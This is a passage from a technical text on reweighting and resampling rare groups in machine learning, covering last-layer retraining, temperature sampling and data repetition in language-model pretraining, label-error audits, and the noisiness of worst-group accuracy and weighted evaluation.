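The method works if the network has learned to recognise both the bird and the background, but its last layer relies too much on the background. Chaudhuri and colleagues applied it to ResNet-50, a standard image network with 2,048 features in its final layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. Average accuracy rose from 89% to 93% on Waterbirds but fell from 95% to 91% on CelebA.

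Earlier studies had reported gains even when the held-out examples were as unbalanced as the training data, which suggested that retraining itself might help. Hill and colleagues tested this by varying the ratio of rare to common examples from 0.05 to 1 in both stages, keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining clearly improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it reduced accuracy when the held-out set was less balanced. They attribute the earlier gains to methods that improve the balance indirectly, for instance by giving more weight to examples on which the first network was less confident.

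Retraining the last layer can also repair a network that performs poorly after weighted training. On CelebA, a whole network trained with class weights had very poor worst-group accuracy. Retraining its last layer on class-balanced data brought that accuracy within one standard deviation of the best class-balancing method for whole networks. The original network had evidently learned useful features despite its poor predictions.

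Weights work better here than in a whole network because there are often more held-out examples than features, so the classifier cannot fit them all. Stromberg and colleagues studied this case for two classes that follow bell curves of the same shape, using squared-error loss. Let r be the number of common examples per rare one, n₁ the number of rare examples and d the number of features. In large samples, the weight on each rare example that makes the two error rates equal is

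r + (r − 1) × d / (2n₁ − d).

With very few features, the best weight is close to r, the usual ratio. In the running example, r is 49 and n₁ is 200, so the best weight is about 56 with 50 features and 97 with 200 features. The extra weight compensates for overfitting. The classifier partly fits each rare example using that example's random quirks, so the example has less influence on the boundary than its weight implies. With 400 or more features, no weight can equalise the errors.

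This result differs from the one in the previous section, where more features called for smaller weights, because the two analyses have different aims and set-ups. The earlier formula minimised average error for a regression whose single intercept was wrong for both groups. Stromberg and colleagues minimise the higher of the two classes' errors, and in their set-up one boundary suits both classes.

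They also derive the error that remains after choosing the best weight. For a given distance between the classes, it depends only on the number of features divided by Kish's effective sample size for equal target shares. With 200 features and class centres four standard deviations apart, the running example gives:

| Common examples kept | Effective sample size | Error in each class |
|---|---|---|
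| 9,800 | 784 | 4.7% |
| 2,000 | 727 | 5.0% |
| 200 | 400 | 9.1% |

With unlimited data the error would be 2.3%. Discarding examples until the groups are equal in size therefore nearly doubles the error here, whereas it gave the best result in Sagawa and colleagues' large networks. Which method is better depends on whether the part of the model being trained can fit all its examples. For a last layer with more held-out examples than features, weighting is the better starting point.

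Real features are seldom independent, so counting them can overstate their effective number. In Chaudhuri and colleagues' networks, four combinations of the 2,048 features accounted for about 99% of the variation. Stromberg and colleagues therefore use an estimate of the effective number of features for images. When they classified hair in CelebA as straight or not, the best weight was larger when they retrained on fewer examples, as the formula predicts.

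A recent method for tabular data also leaves the learned features alone. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* adapts TabPFN, which makes each prediction by comparing a new case with labelled training examples. The method clusters the training examples to estimate their groups, then uses group DRO to adjust only the 8,320 parameters that control these comparisons, about 0.016% of the model. In a simulation where each minority group made up 5% of the training data, examples from the same group contributed 23% of the prediction for a typical minority case before the adjustment and 56% after it.

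## Repeating scarce languages and domains in large-model training

Large language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text from many sources. Developers usually give a scarce language or subject more influence by drawing its text more often instead of multiplying its loss. The model may then train on the same documents many times, and at some point further passes do more harm than good.

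### From corpus sizes to sampling shares

Temperature sampling is a common rule for setting the shares. If language i has nᵢ tokens of text, its share of the training tokens is

share = nᵢ^(1/τ) / Σ nⱼ^(1/τ).

At a temperature τ of 1, each language's share is proportional to its size, and as τ grows, the shares approach equality. In *Upsample or Upweight?*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) report that the multilingual model mT5 effectively used a τ of 3.33. Its corpus had 2,733 times as much English as Swahili, but training drew English only about 11 times as often. This rule flattens the importance weights as in the section on trimming, with an exponent of 1 − 1/τ and a target population in which all languages have equal shares.

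The number of passes over a corpus is its share times the total number of training tokens, divided by its size. Suppose three languages have 900, 90 and 10 billion tokens, and training uses 1,000 billion:

| Temperature | Shares | Passes over each corpus | Average passes per token read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90%, 9%, 1% | 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 70%, 22%, 7% | 0.8, 2.5, 7.4 | 1.6 |
| 3.33 | 57%, 28%, 15% | 0.6, 3.2, 14.7 | 3.4 |
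| Equal shares | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.4, 3.7, 33.3 | 12.5 |

Training for twice as long would double the number of passes over each corpus. The last column is the average number of passes, weighted by how many tokens the model reads from each corpus. With this budget, a corpus's number of passes equals its importance weight, so the last column is also Kish's design effect for those weights.

### The same average gradient with less noise

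Multiplying the loss on rare examples would optimize the same objective as upsampling, but as with balanced sampling, the noise in individual training steps would differ. In the running example, upsampling draws a rare example half of the time, while weighting draws one 2% of the time and multiplies its gradient (the parameter change it contributes) by 25, so rare examples contribute the same amount on average.

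The extra noise shows up in the average squared gradient. If squared gradients average G in both groups, upsampling keeps the average at G, while weighting raises it to (0.02 × 25² + 0.98 × 0.51²) × G, or 12.8G. This factor is again the design effect, and Li, Xu and colleagues prove that it grows with the temperature. Their proof assumes that squared gradients are equally large in every language, but the conclusion that weighting is noisier hardly depends on this. In the running example, weighting would be noisier unless the rare group's squared gradients averaged less than 1/49 of the common group's.

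This noise comes from the random order of the draws, and further training averages it out. Neither further training nor upsampling reduces the noise from having only 200 distinct rare examples.

Li, Xu and colleagues compared upsampling with weighted losses by training models to translate English into Romanian, with 600,000 sentence pairs, and into a second language, with 40 to 56 million. When the second language was Czech, the variance of the gradient's size from batch to batch was 0.62 with upsampling and 2.25 with weighted losses. Upsampling also reduced the validation loss faster at all three temperatures they tried (2, 3 and 5), and its advantage was largest at 5. Given enough training, both methods reached the same loss.

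Faster learning also brings overfitting forward. With French as the second language and a temperature of 3 or 5, the model began to overfit Romanian while its French was still improving. Li, Xu and colleagues therefore used a temperature of 5 for the first half of training and 1 for the second. They tested this schedule on language models, and these were three of the validation losses:

| Temperature | English (2,733 billion tokens) | Chinese (39 billion) | Swahili (1 billion) |
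|---|---|---|---|
| 1 throughout | 2.67 | 4.23 | 4.09 |
| 5 throughout | 2.91 | 3.14 | 3.12 |
| 5, then 1 | 2.75 | 2.56 | 2.94 |

The schedule kept most of English's advantage and did better on the scarcer languages than a constant temperature of 5. A falling temperature may not always be best. *Using Temperature Sampling to Effectively Train Robot Learning Policies on Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) raises the temperature from 1 to 5, so that scarce tasks appear more often near the end. Li, Xu and colleagues compared falling and rising temperatures only for translation into Chinese and Romanian, and the falling temperature gave better results in Romanian.

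### How the loss changes as repetition grows

In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four passes over a dataset are nearly as useful as fresh text. They repeated all the training text, but developers of multilingual models usually repeat only the scarce part. Sedova, Seto and colleagues studied repetition of only the scarce part in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), using more than 2,000 training runs and models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. In the main experiments they mixed 50 million to 1 billion tokens of German with English text that never repeated.

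With more passes over the German text, the loss on new German text first fell and then rose. The best number of passes grew with the length of training and reached 15 to 20, well above the earlier figure of four. Sedova and colleagues attribute the difference to the English text, which keeps supplying new material and so limits memorisation.

At a given number of training tokens, larger models tolerated fewer passes over the German data. They still reached a lower loss than smaller models before their loss began to rise, so a shortage of German data was no reason to prefer a small model. Larger models also trained on more tokens, at about 100 per parameter. With 50 million German tokens available, the best German share was 9.5% for the 101-million-parameter model and 1.9% for one with 539 million. If these shares apply to full training runs, both come to about 20 passes.

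Sedova and colleagues summarise the declining value of repetition with a formula. After r passes over D tokens, the scarce corpus is worth

D × [1 + r₁ × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁))]

tokens, where r₁ is a constant fitted to the runs. If r₁ were 5, four passes would count as 3.3 and twenty as 5.9, and no amount of repetition would count as more than 6. The full formula for the loss adds the fresh text and a penalty that grows with the scarce corpus's share. For any fixed share it predicts that the loss keeps falling as training continues, so it cannot reproduce the rise within a single run.

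It is more useful for choosing the share. At the median, a model trained with the best share would have needed 26% fewer tokens to reach the same loss as one trained with the recommended share. When the recommendation came from a formula that counted repeated text as fresh, the figure was 88%.

The results of two further experiments resemble the trade-off between bias and variance. In one, Sedova and colleagues mixed two scarce sources, Wikipedia and scientific papers, with general web text, and judged the models by their average loss on the two. Shares in proportion to size worked better than equal shares when both sources were small, but equal shares worked better when both were large. This agrees with the regression formula, in which the best weight moves from the training share towards the target share as data increase.

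The other experiment varied how strictly to select high-quality text. The top 1% of documents contained only 26 million tokens, so a model trained on them had to repeat them many times. After 30 billion training tokens, its loss on the target text was 2.80, worse than the 2.33 of a model trained on slightly less suitable text from the 90th to 99th percentiles.

### Some subjects tolerate more repetition

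In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared mathematics, code, Wikipedia and medical text. They first held each subject's share of training fixed while replacing fresh text with repeated text. For mathematics, four passes over a quarter of the text gave almost the same loss as one pass over all of it. For Wikipedia, two passes raised the loss only slightly, but more passes raised it sharply.

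Most developers have no more fresh text of the right kind, so they must choose between repeating what they have and adding general web text. In experiments that compared these options, the loss was lowest after 5 to 6 passes for mathematics, 4 to 5 for code, and 3 to 4 for Wikipedia and medical text. A third pass over Wikipedia can therefore be better than more web pages, though it is a poor substitute for new encyclopedia articles.

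As in earlier studies, Li, Gu and colleagues found that larger models did best with fewer passes when all models trained on the same number of tokens. But when the number of tokens grew in proportion to the number of parameters, as it usually does in practice, the best number of passes rose slightly with model size. A number of passes that is safe for a small model should therefore be safe for a larger one if both train on the same number of tokens per parameter.

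The two studies disagree about whether the size of the scarce corpus affects the best number of passes over it. Li, Gu and colleagues found that it hardly did, but they varied the size only fourfold. Sedova and colleagues varied it 25-fold in their experiments with two scarce sources, and the best number of passes fell from about 30 for the smallest corpora to below 7 for the largest.

The timing of passes also matters. Developers usually lower the learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter change, towards the end of training. Li, Gu and colleagues found that models tolerated less repetition when this decline began earlier. They suggest that a model fits repeated text more closely when the learning rate is low. If so, repeating scarce text should do less damage early in training, which is a reason to lower the temperature as training proceeds.

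Repeating only part of a dataset can also help if the model has not yet learned that part. In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on mathematics problems, duplicating those that a small model was slow to learn. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, average accuracy on six tests rose from 54.5% to 55.7%. Duplicating the same number of randomly chosen problems gave 54.2%, and duplicating easy ones gave 53.0%.

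### Batch size and regularisation

The best number of passes also depends on the training settings. Min (2026, *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*) trained models on only a 1-billion-token corpus, and tuned the learning rate and weight decay (a pull towards smaller parameters) for each batch size. Reducing the batch from 512 sequences to 64 raised the best number of passes from 8 to 20 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and lowered its loss from 3.124 to 2.977. For a 153-million-parameter model, tuning the batch size raised the best number of passes from 40 to 112.

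Small batches make gradients noisier, which probably keeps the model from fitting the repeated text too closely. The benefit has a limit. The large model did worse on new text with batches of 16 than with batches of 64, even though it fitted its training text better.

Min then recombined documents into new sequences on every pass, used the same parameters to represent tokens at the model's input and output, and applied weight decay to those parameters too. The best number of passes rose further, to 32 for the large model and 240 for the small one.

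These results complicate the case for upsampling over loss weighting. Upsampling's lower gradient noise helps while the text is fresh, but some noise seems to protect against overfitting once the text repeats. This may partly explain why upsampling led to overfitting on Romanian so quickly. A fair comparison would tune the batch size separately for each method.

### What a second language adds

Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026), in *Mix, Don't Tune*, asked whether a developer with little text in one language should tune the training settings or add text in another. They had 200 million tokens of Arabic and practically unlimited English, and trained about 1,000 models with 150 million to 1.43 billion parameters.

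Adding English data did not help the smallest model. For the largest, it reduced the loss on Arabic by 12.9%, while tuning the learning rate and weight decay reduced the loss by 3.1%. A 600-million-parameter model trained on both languages had a lower Arabic loss than a tuned 1.43-billion-parameter model trained only on Arabic (2.870 against 2.995).

Adding English also changed how much repetition was useful. On Arabic alone, with settings carried over from the smallest model, the smallest model reached its lowest loss after 69 passes over the text and the largest after only 7. With English in the mixture, the best plan for the largest model allowed about 50 passes over the Arabic text, which made up 10% of training. The bilingual runs used far more computation, up to 97 billion tokens compared with 20 billion, but more computation would not have helped the largest Arabic-only model because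 its loss had already begun to rise.

Jeha and colleagues estimated that adding English text reduced the loss as much as having 2.1 times as much distinct Arabic text would have for the 380-million-parameter model, and 3.2 times as much for the largest. The benefit looked larger on simple science questions translated into Arabic. After tuning, the largest bilingual model answered 41.4% correctly, where guessing would give 25%. This was within 0.6 points of an Arabic-only model of the same size trained on ten times as much distinct Arabic text. The English text probably supplied facts missing from the Arabic, but this evidence comes from a single machine-translated test.

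### Equal shares in speech recognition

The text studies suggest that giving a very small language an equal share would repeat it too often. Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Omnilingual ASR*, found the opposite for a speech-recognition system covering more than 1,600 languages. Their sampling rule has two exponents that play the same role as 1/τ. Setting both to 0 gives equal shares, and setting both to 1 gives shares in proportion to size. These were the average percentages of characters that the system got wrong:

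| Amount of training data | Equal shares | Intermediate settings | In proportion to size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 21.1 | 23.1 to 24.4 | 26.4 |
| Medium | 6.1 | 7.6 to 8.7 | 8.1 |
| High | 6.3 | 6.5 to 6.8 | 6.8 |

Equal shares were best even for the languages with the most data, which lost part of their share.

One likely reason is that the system's encoder, the part that processes sound, had already trained on 4.3 million hours of speech without transcripts. The system mainly had to learn from the transcribed recordings how sounds correspond to letters, and much of that carries over from one language to another. The results also average over languages, so a language with five hours of recordings counts as much as any other in its category. Giving languages equal shares of the training data therefore comes close to matching the target population implied by that average.

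The scarce languages also seem to have still been on the falling part of the curve, where more repetition helps. Keren and colleagues trained multilingual models further on single languages, each with 5 to 10 hours of recordings. With the smallest model, this reduced the error rate in all 11 languages they tried, for example from 10.4% to 2.9% in Upper Sorbian. The additional training took 5,000 steps on 32 processors. If each processor handled just ten seconds of speech per step, that would be 444 hours of speech, or at least 44 passes through a language's recordings.

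Transcription may also suit repetition because the correct transcript of a recording is rarely in doubt, whereas many words can plausibly come next in a text. Equal shares are still not safe in general, because a longer run with the same shares would make more passes over the smallest languages and might eventually overfit them.

### Overfitting and effective sample size

Repeating data does not increase the effective sample size, because thirty-three passes over 10 billion tokens still contain only 10 billion distinct tokens. The declining value of each additional pass is broadly what we would expect from this.

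A simplified model that Li, Gu and colleagues analysed makes the connection more precise. Each fact is a separate parameter, which starts at zero and has m noisy observations in the training data. Each pass moves the parameter part of the way towards the average of those observations. Once it has covered a fraction f of the distance, the expected squared error is

(1 − f)² × s² + f² × σ²/m,

where s² is the average squared size of the true value and σ² is the variance of the noise. The first term is what the model has yet to learn, and the second is the noise it has absorbed. When f reaches 1, the second term is σ²/m, the ordinary variance of an average of m values. This is the variance that effective sample size describes, and a model that stops earlier takes on only part of it.

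The error is lowest when f = ms² / (ms² + σ²). Weight smoothing uses the same fraction to set the weight on a small group's own average, so stopping early is a form of shrinkage. Suppose m = 1, s² = 1, and each pass covers 20% of the remaining distance. With a noise variance of 1, the best f is 0.5, reached after about 3 passes. With a noise variance of 0.1, the best f is 0.91, reached after about 11 passes. This could explain why mathematics can be repeated more times than encyclopedia text before repetition does harm. In the experiments, subjects with a lower final loss tended to do best with more passes (a correlation of −0.94), but there were only four subjects.

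Effective sample size cannot predict the best number of passes because it depends only on the weights. Min's large model did best with 8, 20 or 32 passes over the same corpus, depending on the training settings. The standard calculation also assumes that training continues until the weighted loss is as low as possible, but large-model training usually stops well before that.

Transfer between languages is a second reason for the mismatch. When the aim is an average within the rare group, the common group's examples add nothing to the effective sample size in Kish's formula. But English text can improve a large model's Arabic as much as doubling or tripling the Arabic text would. The effective sample size of the scarce language alone then understates the useful data, and it cannot show how much English to add.

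In the three-language example, a temperature of 3.33 results in about 15 passes over the smallest corpus. That was close to the best number of passes for German mixed with English, but several times the best number for Wikipedia. Before a full run, a developer can train a small model with the same shares, number of passes and tokens per parameter, and check whether its loss on new text in the scarce language has started to rise.

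## Checking a weighted model for label errors and chance results

Weighting an example multiplies its effect on training even when its label is wrong. If ten of the 200 rare examples in the running example are mislabeled, those ten make up only 0.1% of the training set but carry 2.5% of the total weight, and each counts about 49 times as much as a common example. The finished model is also hard to judge, because a test set with few rare cases gives a noisy score for the group that the weights should help.

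### What a few wrong labels can do

In the single-number model, the rare cases average 1. If the recorded values of ten of them average 0 instead, the group's average falls to 0.95, and the fully weighted result centres on 0.475 rather than 0.5. This 0.025 bias is not much smaller than the standard error of 0.036, and more data with the same error rate would not reduce it. The same errors would move the unweighted result by only 0.001.

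Mistakes in the common group can do more damage if they move examples into the rare one. If 1% of the 9,800 common cases are wrongly recorded as rare, those 98 cases join the 200 real rare cases and make up about a third of the group.

A label error can easily move an example into a rare group when the label helps define the group, as in Waterbirds, where each group combines a kind of bird with a background. A land bird on land that is mislabeled "water bird" joins the smallest group, which has 56 training images. Mislabeling 1% of the 3,498 land birds on land would add about 35 images to that group.

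Waterbirds contains errors of this kind, which *MaskTune* (2022) attributes to species with similar names. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, noticed their effect after making the task harder, so that the water birds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in testing. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 91.7% on this version and 90.6% on the original data, although the harder version should have lowered it. After they corrected the labels of three species in the original data, accuracy there rose to 94.1%. That increase of 3.5 points is larger than the 1.6-point spread, before the correction, among the five methods they tested that use group labels. Part of the increase may come from fairer scoring, since correcting the whole dataset changes test labels as well as training labels.

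*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* added errors on purpose by flipping training labels at random. These were the worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds:

| Labels flipped | Group DRO | Correction from neighbouring examples | Weights from a checked reference set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.6% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| 10% | 72.9% | 82.4% | 89.4% |
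| 20% | 54.3% | 74.7% | 87.9% |
| 30% | 52.2% | 68.9% | 85.3% |

Even a 10% label error rate may be so harmful because of how it changes the smallest group, water birds on land. If groups are assigned by recorded label, about 350 mislabeled land birds join the 50 water birds that still have the right label, so seven-eighths of the group is wrong.

The second method builds on *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024), which corrects labels using those of similar examples. This works only if most of the neighbours' labels are right. When only the rare groups had label errors, worst-group accuracy fell from 88.1% with 10% of their labels wrong to 7.5% with 60% wrong. The third method gives more weight to training images that resemble a small validation set with clean labels. It still reached 78.3% with 60% of the rare groups' labels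 wrong, but it needs trustworthy labels for those groups in the validation set.

### Why high losses lead to wrong labels

Some methods, such as Just Train Twice from the section on finite samples, have no group labels for the training data, so they upweight the examples that a model gets wrong. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (2022) points out a conflict between methods for rare groups, which look for informative examples among those with a high loss, and methods for noisy labels, which assume that examples with a low loss are probably labeled correctly.

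Suppose a two-class dataset has 10,000 labels, 1% of them wrong at random, and a first model predicts the true class in 94.5% of cases. The model's prediction differs from the recorded label for 5.5% of the correctly labelled examples, or about 545, and for 94.5% of the mislabelled ones, or about 95. Wrong labels then make up 15% of the upweighted set. If 10% of all labels were wrong, they would make up two-thirds of the set.

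Upweighting a correctly labelled common example by mistake is much less serious than upweighting a mislabelled one. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) flagged about twice as many Waterbirds images as the rare groups contain, and rebalancing still raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. To avoid upweighting mislabelled examples, *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) allows extra weight only for groups that a simple rule can describe, since randomly mislabelled examples do not form such a group.

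Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026), in *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, studied a related technique. Importance sampling in this sense visits some examples more often during training and makes the step for each visit smaller in proportion, so that the average step stays the same. Visiting examples in proportion to the size of their gradients gives the least noisy steps. Horváth and colleagues prove that

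share of visits to mislabelled examples = their share of the data × (their average score / the overall average score),

where the score sets how often the method visits an example. In one experiment they gave wrong labels to a quarter of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and chose the images with the largest gradients. The mislabelled images had 3.3 times the average score, so they received 83% of the visits. The network ended at 10% accuracy, which is chance, while ordinary uniform sampling reached 74.9%.

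Random errors had a different effect. With a quarter of the labels flipped at random, gradient-based sampling picked mislabeled examples 2.5 times as often as uniform sampling did, but it reached 86.0% accuracy, compared with 77.7% for uniform sampling. Picking mislabeled examples more often therefore doesn't necessarily lower accuracy, perhaps because the smaller steps compensate for it.

Upweighting has no such compensation, so a closer parallel is another of their experiments, in which they trained only on the quarter of images with the largest prediction errors. With 10% of labels flipped at random, accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.8% for a random quarter. With clean labels, the figures were 83.6% and 87.8%, so most of the harm came from the wrong labels.

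### Auditing the most heavily weighted examples

Because the weights show which labels matter most, an audit can start there:

1. Sort the training examples by weight and find the smallest set that carries half of the total. In the running example, this is the 200 rare examples.
2. Review the whole set if it is small enough. Otherwise, draw examples for review with a probability proportional to their weight. The fraction of wrong labels among them estimates the share of the total weight that rests on wrong labels.
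3. Ask someone who knows the subject to label these examples, and assign them to groups, without seeing the recorded labels or the model's predictions.
4. Check a random sample of common examples for rare cases that someone recorded as common.
5. Do the same for the validation and test sets.
6. Retrain with the corrected labels, then again without the few heaviest examples, and compare the predictions for rare cases.

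Expertise matters most for rare categories. For *Bugs in the Data* (2022), experts checked wildlife photographs in ImageNet, a large image dataset. Of the images labeled "kit fox", which is a species, 92% showed the young of other foxes. The error rate was 15.5% for classes that named a single species and 9.2% for broader classes. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) found many mix-ups between weasels, minks, polecats and ferrets in both the training and validation images, so the fifth step is necessary.

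A small review of the labels can be useful. If 60 randomly chosen rare examples have no wrong labels, the group's label error rate is unlikely to be above 5%.

Horváth and colleagues also describe a way to find likely label errors automatically. They train three small networks briefly and flag every example whose recorded label is given a probability below one half by all three. With a quarter of CIFAR-10 mislabelled, 88% of the flagged examples were wrong, and the flags caught 80% of all the errors. Networks that train for longer start to memorise wrong labels and miss them. In a dataset with a rare group, the flags will probably also catch many correct examples, since a network that has learned to rely on the background will give a low probability to the correct label for a water bird on land. Using the flags to choose which examples a person checks first is therefore safer than deleting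 the flagged examples automatically.

### How noisy a group's accuracy is

If a model is right on a fraction a of n test cases from a group, the standard error of that accuracy is

√[a × (1 − a) / n].

For 80% accuracy on 50 cases, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. Most of the gains in earlier sections are smaller than 5.7 points. For example, learned weights raised worst-group accuracy by 2.8 points on Waterbirds and 1.3 on CelebA. Reducing the standard error to one point at the same accuracy would require 1,600 cases.

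*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates how large a disparity must be to be detectable in a group of a given size. The calculation is for how often a model gives a group a negative prediction, but the same reasoning applies to errors. Suppose a model errs on 10% of all cases. At the usual 5% significance level, a group of 10 would need an error rate of 40% to count as worse off, a group of 50 would need 20%, and a group of 200 would need 14%.

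A test set can contain extra rare cases even if the training set cannot. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) explains that the Waterbirds validation and test sets have equal numbers of land and water backgrounds for each kind of bird, because the rare groups would otherwise be too small to measure well. To get an overall accuracy, researchers average the groups' accuracies, weighting each by the group's share of the training data. Someone with a different target population can weight by the group shares in that population instead.

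### The lowest of several noisy scores

Worst-group accuracy also tends to underestimate the model's true accuracy on its worst group. If four groups each have a true accuracy of 80% and 50 test cases, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 74% by chance. With 12 groups it will average about 70%, and with 100 groups about 65%. The bias is small only if one group is so much worse than the others that it nearly always has the lowest score.

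This can make weighting look effective when it has had no effect. If someone upweights whichever of the four groups scored 74% and then tests the model on new cases from that group, the expected score is 80% even if the model hasn't changed.

*Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) suggests averaging the three lowest group accuracies. This is steadier than the minimum, but it still selects groups partly for bad luck. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that other common summaries, including the gap between the best and worst groups, also exaggerate the differences. They recommend estimating the variance between groups and subtracting the part that noise explains:

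true variance between groups ≈ observed variance − average squared standard error.

Suppose four groups of 50 score 88%, 84%, 78% and 70%. The observed variance is 61, which is a standard deviation of 7.8 points. Subtracting the average squared standard error, 31, leaves 30, so the estimated true standard deviation is about 5.5 points.

Bootstrapping an interval around this figure adds a second round of sampling noise, because it resamples the test cases, so each resample needs a correction nearly twice as large. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 cases each, with true accuracies from 10% to 90%. Without any correction, only 15.4% of the supposed 95% intervals contained the true variance. The single correction raised this to 67.6%, and the double one to 94.9%. On the Adult income data, the uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences between racial groups, and between age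 groups, in how often the model recognised high earners, but the intervals included zero after the double correction.

Tuning adds a bias in the other direction. Researchers commonly choose settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, as Jo and colleagues did. Suppose 20 settings all give the rare group a true accuracy of 80%, and the validation set has 50 rare cases. If the scores were independent, the best score would average about 90%. In practice the models share the same validation cases and many of the same mistakes, so the excess is smaller, but the winning setting may still have won by luck. Testing it on separate data will show that its score was inflated, but won't identify a better setting. The average loss on rare cases is often a steadier guide than accuracy, because it changes gradually, even when no prediction crosses the threshold.

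### Comparing two models fairly

If two models each have 80% accuracy on separate sets of 50 cases, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 8 points. Testing both on the same cases usually reduces that error, since similar models tend to fail on the same cases. Only the cases that exactly one model gets right affect the difference.

Suppose that, out of 50 cases, the weighted model alone is right on five and the unweighted model alone is right on two. The weighted model's gain is 3 in 50, or 6 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.2 points. Two equally good models would split seven disagreements at least this unevenly 45% of the time. Even if the weighted model were right in every disagreement, it would need six of them, a gain of 12 points, to reach the 5% significance level.

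Training is random too, because the starting values and the order of examples vary with the random seed. In one of the harder tests by Jo and colleagues, a method's worst-group accuracy was 56.3%, with a spread of ±11.2 points over three runs. The 23.5-point gain in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* comes from a single seed, as the paper acknowledges. The gain is probably too large to be luck, but one run is not enough to rank the method against others that score within a few points of it. Horváth and colleagues repeated one comparison with seven seeds. Their method beat random selection by 7.2 points, which was 15.5 times the standard error of the difference.

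Running more seeds does not replace adding test cases. If every run uses the same 50 rare cases, most of the 5.7-point error remains after averaging over seeds. A good report therefore gives both the spread across seeds and a confidence interval for the difference between the models, computed by resampling the test cases.

### Weighting the evaluation

An evaluation needs weights whenever the test set's mix differs from that of the target population. The diabetes experiment by Oh and colleagues, introduced in the first section, shows how much this can matter. Their NHANES sample had an average age of 53.9 and a diabetes rate of 14.9%, compared with 48.8 and 12.1% for US adults. They predicted diabetes from age and body mass index. The weighted version of their ranking score, AUROC, counts each pair of one person with diabetes and one without in proportion to the product of their weights.

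| Boosted trees | AUROC, raw sample | AUROC, weighted evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without weights | 0.782 | 0.809 (interval 0.786 to 0.827) |
| Trained with weights | 0.782 | 0.830 (interval 0.815 to 0.845) |
| Without weights, cross-validated | 0.739 | 0.768 |
| With weights, cross-validated | 0.736 | 0.763 |

Weighted training seems to do slightly better in the first two rows, although the intervals overlap. It does not in the last two rows, where models with the same settings were scored on people left out of training. The scores there are also 0.04 to 0.07 lower, which suggests that the models in the first two rows were scored at least partly on their own training data. That would give weighted training an unfair advantage, because it fits the model most closely to the people who count most in the weighted score.

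NHANES recruits people in clusters by area, and neighbours may resemble each other, so a random split can make a model look better than it is. When Oh and colleagues kept each cluster together, weighted training again did slightly worse (0.756 against 0.763), but only six of the 15 planned rounds were usable.

In cross-validation, weighting the evaluation changed the score by about 0.03, while weighting the training changed it by less than 0.01. Oh and colleagues advise starting with weighted evaluation if only one is possible. This order also makes sense because the evaluation can show whether weighted training is worth adding. However, weighting the evaluation also increases variance. For a logistic regression on the same data, the interval around the weighted score was about 40% wider than the interval around the unweighted score.

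Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, found that unweighted evaluation can also hide differences between groups. They used prediction sets, which list several possible answers and should include the true one a chosen share of the time, here 90%. For each held-out case, the method scores how poorly the true answer fits the model's predictions. It then finds the cutoff that would include 90% of those answers and applies it to new cases. They used a survey of 4,591 US adults to predict, on a five-point scale, how people expected AI to affect the country, and compared 12 groups defined by race and education.

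Overall coverage was close to 90%. The gap between the best-covered and worst-covered groups averaged 11.5 points without survey weights and 13.5 points with them, over 100 random splits of the data. The difference averaged two points, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points across splits.

Much of the 13.5-point gap is probably noise. When Rafe and Das averaged each group's coverage over all the splits before comparing groups, coverage ranged only from 86.7% to 92.3%, a gap of 5.6 points. The smallest group had about 31 test cases per split, so its coverage in a single split has a standard error of more than 5 points. Unequal weights make each group's coverage noisier, and this alone would widen the gap between the highest and lowest groups. The weighted figure is the right one for the population, but the experiment does not show how much of the extra two points is a real disparity.

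One possible remedy, setting a separate cutoff for each group, widened the gap by a further 1.3 points. Some of these cutoffs were based on only 32 to 45 people. Moving small groups' cutoffs towards the overall cutoff removed this increase, but was not clearly better than using a single cutoff for everyone.

### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Removing a few heavily weighted examples changes many predictions | The result rests on too few examples, and their labels need checking first |
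| The rare group's training loss stays high after other groups' losses have fallen | Wrong labels, or outcomes that are harder to predict in that group |
| Accuracy rises when the task becomes harder | Wrong labels in the test set |
| A different group comes last with each seed or data split | The groups may not differ, and the minimum is mostly noise |
| A large validation gain shrinks on the test set | Too many settings tried on too few rare cases |
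| Weighted training wins only on the data it was fitted to | Overfitting to the examples with large weights |
| One model's weighted and unweighted scores differ clearly | The test set's mix is wrong for the target population |
| Overall accuracy is stable but one group's miss rate rises | The weights have changed the objective and moved errors between groups, as Ionescu and colleagues found |

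## Collecting more rare cases or modelling the groups jointly

Every method so far uses the same 200 rare examples. If those are too few, the alternatives are to collect more or to fit a model in which each group's estimate also uses data from the other groups.

### What one more rare example is worth

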